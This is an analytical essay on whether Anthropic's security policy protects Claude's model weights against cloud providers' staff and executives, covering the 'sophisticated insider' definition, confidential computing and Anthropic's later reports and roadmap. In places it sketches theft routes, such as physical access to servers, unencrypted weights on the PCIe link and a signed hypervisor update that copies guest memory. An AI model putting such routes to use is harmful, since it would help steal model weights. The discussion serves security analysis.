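Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties security measures to how dangerous a model could be. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reproduces the version that applied during the dispute. That version requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it lists corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

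Habryka reasoned as follows:

1. Weights are at most as secure as the provider that hosts them.
2. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, which includes any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres that these three companies run.
4. An espionage team with a senior executive's backing would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers there.
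5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

The first premise holds for a server with plain passthrough. GPU confidential computing is meant to make it false by letting the host's software read only encrypted data, but the cheap physical attacks of 2025 weaken that protection against the people who own the building.

The second premise depends on the policy's exceptions. One exception covers about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to build new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about. Habryka argued that a provider's team wouldn't need such an attack, and that a list including companies like Amazon and Google would be much longer than ten. It would also be odd for a promise of protection from corporate spies to exempt the companies with the most use for a rival's model.

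For the third premise, Habryka relied on the long list of cloud regions where customers can use Claude. This is indirect evidence, since a provider can forward requests from one region to another. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report does list all three companies' platforms among those where it serves Claude Opus 4.6, but it doesn't list the buildings that hold the weights.

The fourth premise is that an executive could order staff to alter the access logs, or to redirect the setup of a new Anthropic server to a machine of their choice. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs, and doubted that it could confirm where the machines were even with them. This was an outsider's guess, but AWS publishes nothing that would give a customer such evidence.

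Habryka cited the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic to support the fifth premise, reading its recommendations as a sign that Anthropic's providers had not yet met them. Recommendations are weak evidence of what any particular provider has done. The premise is still plausible, because without confidential computing the weights cross the PCIe link unencrypted.

### Whether a provider would try

Several people found the scenario far-fetched. Karnofsky doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI becomes far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued that the theft would be a felony that would send executives to prison and permanently damage the company.

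Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely, and guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of this kind of work and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Habryka compared such a theft to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which executives carried out for what Habryka considered a smaller gain.

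Habryka also described conditions under which theft might be profitable. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights raises its chance of having that model by ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of the company's value, so the theft would be profitable on average if getting caught cost less than 30% of that value. Only a large loss would outweigh the expected gain, but the calculation leaves out prison sentences, which matter more to the executives who would have to order the theft than to shareholders.

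Provider staff are unlikely to attempt an attack, which is a good reason for Anthropic to spend its security budget elsewhere. But that doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, because its policy lists types of attacker and makes no exception for those who probably won't try.

### What Anthropic replied

Clinton replied that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Clinton could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support. Clinton replied in a brief email that a policy update of 14 May 2025, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", dealt with these concerns.

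The first reply is about controls, and Anthropic lists the ones it requires of outside partners:

- multi-factor authentication
- code review by more than one person
- access according to an employee's role, with approval for access to deployed models
- checks on the integrity of software
- logical separation between systems
- protections against insiders
- audit logs
- penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in

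These are good defences against a single employee or a thief with a stolen password. The list doesn't include confidential computing or attestation by the chip makers. The provider also operates every defence on the list, so its management could change them. Even if Clinton is right that Anthropic applies the same standard everywhere, Habryka could still be right that the standard doesn't stop a provider acting as a company.

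Karnofsky argued instead that the May update had put the threat Habryka described outside the policy. Anthropic's main worry about models at this level was individuals or small groups of terrorists, so it needed security that would stop most opportunistic thieves. A large cloud company that stole Claude would probably use it to compete, which could hurt Anthropic badly without making a terrorist attack much more likely.

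### Three meanings of "insider"

Whether the May update excludes provider staff depends on one word. Under the policy, a sophisticated insider is an insider who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The policy doesn't define "insider" itself. The people in the dispute used or discussed three meanings:

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | A provider technician who can reach the servers | Anthropic's promise about that technician |
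|---|---|---|
| Only people who work for Anthropic | Is an outsider | Covers a technician working for an espionage team |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the machines | Is a sophisticated insider | Does not apply |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Is not a sophisticated insider | Applies |

Habryka defended the narrowest meaning. The policy's text supports it, because the definition is in a footnote to the words "internal employees". Habryka had also asked between 5 and 15 people, as well as Claude and Gemini, and they agreed with this reading. The chatbots' answers add little, since they were based only on the same ambiguous text.

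Karnofsky found the broader use natural and cited the US agency CISA's definition of insider threats. People with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and a company has its own motives for keeping their number small. Anthropic's requirements for partners partly fit this view, since they treat a partner's employees as a possible insider threat.

Habryka estimated that the broad meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, and that readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that it would cover fewer people outside Anthropic than inside, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

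That answer brought out the third meaning. Karnofsky had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights, but the policy refers to access to the *systems* that process them. Karnofsky asked around but still didn't know why Anthropic had worded it that way. A data-centre technician can often reach a server without being authorised to see what is on it, so under this meaning the promise again covers most provider staff.

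Karnofsky accepted this and had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought such strong protection was unlikely. Their disagreement had shifted from a definition to whether a technician could get the weights out, and neither had public evidence that could settle it.

Another commenter on Habryka's post pointed out that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account and using that person's access. If the exclusion covers a large share of technical staff, it is therefore doubtful that Anthropic is highly protected from organised crime either, despite the policy's promise.

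### Nitro and physical access

One commenter defended the providers by citing AWS's promise of no operator access on the Nitro System and NCC Group's review of it. The commenter presented AWS as typical of competently run clouds and argued that Habryka had confused standing next to a server with having access to it.

The commenter's argument is a strong answer to part of Habryka's case. Habryka suggested that data-centre executives could probably log in to accounts on the machines, and the Nitro design removes such logins. But the commenter relied on NCC Group's review for more than it covered, since it left out physical security and the hypervisor. AWS's design is also no evidence about Google or Microsoft, which build their own hosts.

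Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that a "mildly sophisticated" security team could get the unencrypted weights if given the typical rack running Claude. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this on a frontier model, and weights in a GPU's own memory are much harder to probe than weights in main memory or on the PCIe link. Still, a team that controls the building could take its time and practise on identical machines.

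Neither side discussed the simplest method, which is a signed hypervisor update that copies guests' memory. An executive who can command an espionage team might also be able to order such an update. It would not require anyone to visit the data centre, and Nitro's lack of logins would not prevent it.

Habryka was also suspicious of Microsoft, whose partnership with Anthropic became public on the day of the post. Habryka believed Microsoft's data centres had a worse security reputation than Amazon's or Google's, so even attackers without a state's resources might now be able to steal the weights. Habryka said this was far from certain, and a general reputation is weak evidence about the particular servers that hold Claude.

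### The February 2026 Risk Report

Karnofsky had promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and published its first Risk Report under the new one. Anthropic still claims to protect ASL-3 weights from most non-state attackers, including corporate spies, but not from sophisticated insiders.

Its definition of a sophisticated insider again refers to access to "systems that process model weights", the phrase Karnofsky had been unable to explain. The report doesn't specify whether a cloud company's staff can be insiders, so a reader of the new text could repeat the whole argument of the previous November.

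Anthropic is more open about why it sets that limit. Its earlier policy excluded the most capable outside attackers on the grounds that testing should show they would gain little from the model. The February report says it leaves out both sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods because stopping them would take more investment in security than Anthropic has made so far.

The report also lists ten notable security controls. The table sorts them by what they could do against a provider employee who can already read the host's memory.

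| Controls | What they restrict | Effect on that employee |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person; hardware security keys; approved devices only; hourly sign-in for privileged cloud accounts | Use of Anthropic's accounts | None, because the employee doesn't need an Anthropic account |
| A list of permitted programs | Software on Anthropic employees' devices | None |
| Limits on where weights may be stored; rejection of sensitive requests from unapproved networks | Requests to cloud services | Little, if the provider's own software enforces them |
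| Limits on outbound bandwidth; separation of networks; central monitoring | Movement and copying of data | Some, if the employee has no control over the network |

Most of these controls protect against people who break into Anthropic or work there, and most attempts to steal the weights would probably begin that way. They do little to stop a host from reading the weights directly. Anthropic calls these controls "notable" and withholds some details for public safety, and in 2025 it counted more than 100 new controls for ASL-3. It may therefore have undisclosed defences against providers, but an outsider can't assume that it does.

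Anthropic's 2025 account of how thieves might get in has a similar emphasis. Its examples of physical attacks are break-ins at offices, hidden surveillance devices and pressure on employees. It lists cloud companies under supply-chain attacks, as possible victims of a hacker, and does not describe a cloud company as the thief.

### The August report and uneven providers

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the section on weight security keeps the same exclusions and adds that no frontier developer can yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods.

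The August report also gives three reasons to expect the problem to get harder. First, Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity at companies whose security maturity is "uneven", in the blog's paraphrase. Second, AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Third, as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or copy Claude through its normal services, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

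If providers differ this much, holding them all to one written standard doesn't protect the weights equally. Two providers can both have audit logs and penetration tests while only one has removed logins from its hosts. A thief can target the weaker provider, because every copy of the weights is equally useful.

### RAND's levels and the industry's targets

Developers often describe their security targets using the five levels in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. Each level is meant to stop stronger attackers than the one below it. Security level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 should stop routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers, and SL5 should stop those powers' top-priority operations.

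RAND recommends confidential computing to protect weights while a model runs. For SL5, it also looks to hardware that would keep the weights inside and let users only run the model, though no suitable version exists yet. On an eight-GPU server, this hardware would have to protect the links between GPUs as well as each chip. A server designed to give the provider's operators no access would not be enough at either level, because it depends on the provider's software and management, which a state could try to subvert.

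Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry reach security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, create new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 more widely. It does not promise to reach SL4 on its own, arguing that a developer that paused to meet such a standard alone could lose its place to less careful rivals.

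The new policy also says that developers would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights if a credible system of oversight bound them all. This condition bears on Habryka's case because Google is both Anthropic's provider and its competitor. Under such a system, Anthropic could reasonably rely on regulators to deter Google from stealing Claude. Without one, the policy's reasoning suggests that SL4 security has to stop attacks by a rival provider too.

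For models that can automate research, Anthropic also wants protection from malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including a company's chief executive. It describes these insiders as the developer's employees and contractors. Applying the same standard to a cloud company's chief executive would rule out any arrangement that depends on the provider's good faith.

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a May 2024 post, OpenAI called for GPUs whose identity can be verified and for model weights that stay encrypted until they reach an authorised GPU. The provider's storage and host software would then be unable to read the weights. OpenAI was describing what it wants the industry to build, not promising that its own providers already work this way.

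Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends higher RAND levels for more dangerous capabilities. Google runs its models in its own data centres, so a technician who services the servers works for the same company as the researchers who trained the model and is an insider under any of the three meanings. Google can set that technician's access rules directly, while Anthropic has to negotiate such rules with its cloud providers.

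### Plans for bare metal and attestation

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. It said both areas matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare metal servers. The goals are part of a wider programme in which Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027.

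If Anthropic owned the building, no cloud provider would be involved, but Anthropic would have to control its own technicians and contractors. Using bare metal in someone else's building would still leave the provider's staff beside the machines. The two new goals match these remaining risks well, but the roadmap describes its goals as subject to change, so they are weaker than a contractual promise.

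Confidential computing has had a less certain place in these plans. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company considered seven ambitious security research projects, including a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout the development of its models. By April it had chosen two others: a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, and a way to prove which weights produced a model's output. The second can reveal that someone has swapped or altered a model, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying one.

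In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it was planning to use them for inference.

The clearest description of what Anthropic wants from its hardware is in a job advertisement. Anthropic's *Security Software Engineer, Platform Integration*, which is undated, seeks someone to build software that checks a server's attestation before any work can run on it. The engineer's tasks include:

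- comparing every component in the trusted computing base with approved reference values
- checking that the connections between machines match what the system reports
- confirming that processors and the links between chips encrypt their data
- proving that hardware debugging is off
- extending these checks to accelerators and the channels that connect them

Several of these tasks address gaps that remain on rented GPU servers, such as the lack of signed evidence about NVLink routing. The engineer also has to decide what Anthropic will require of partners whose hardware doesn't yet expose a chain of signed identities from the chip upwards. A second Anthropic job advertisement, *Platform Hardware Security Engineer*, covers secure startup for processors, BMCs and switches on bare metal.

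Job advertisements show only what a company intends to build, so Anthropic may already have parts of this system or may be years from finishing it. The requirements for partners matter most for locking out provider staff, because Anthropic can write software to check a signed report, but only the provider and the chip makers can supply one that covers the whole server.
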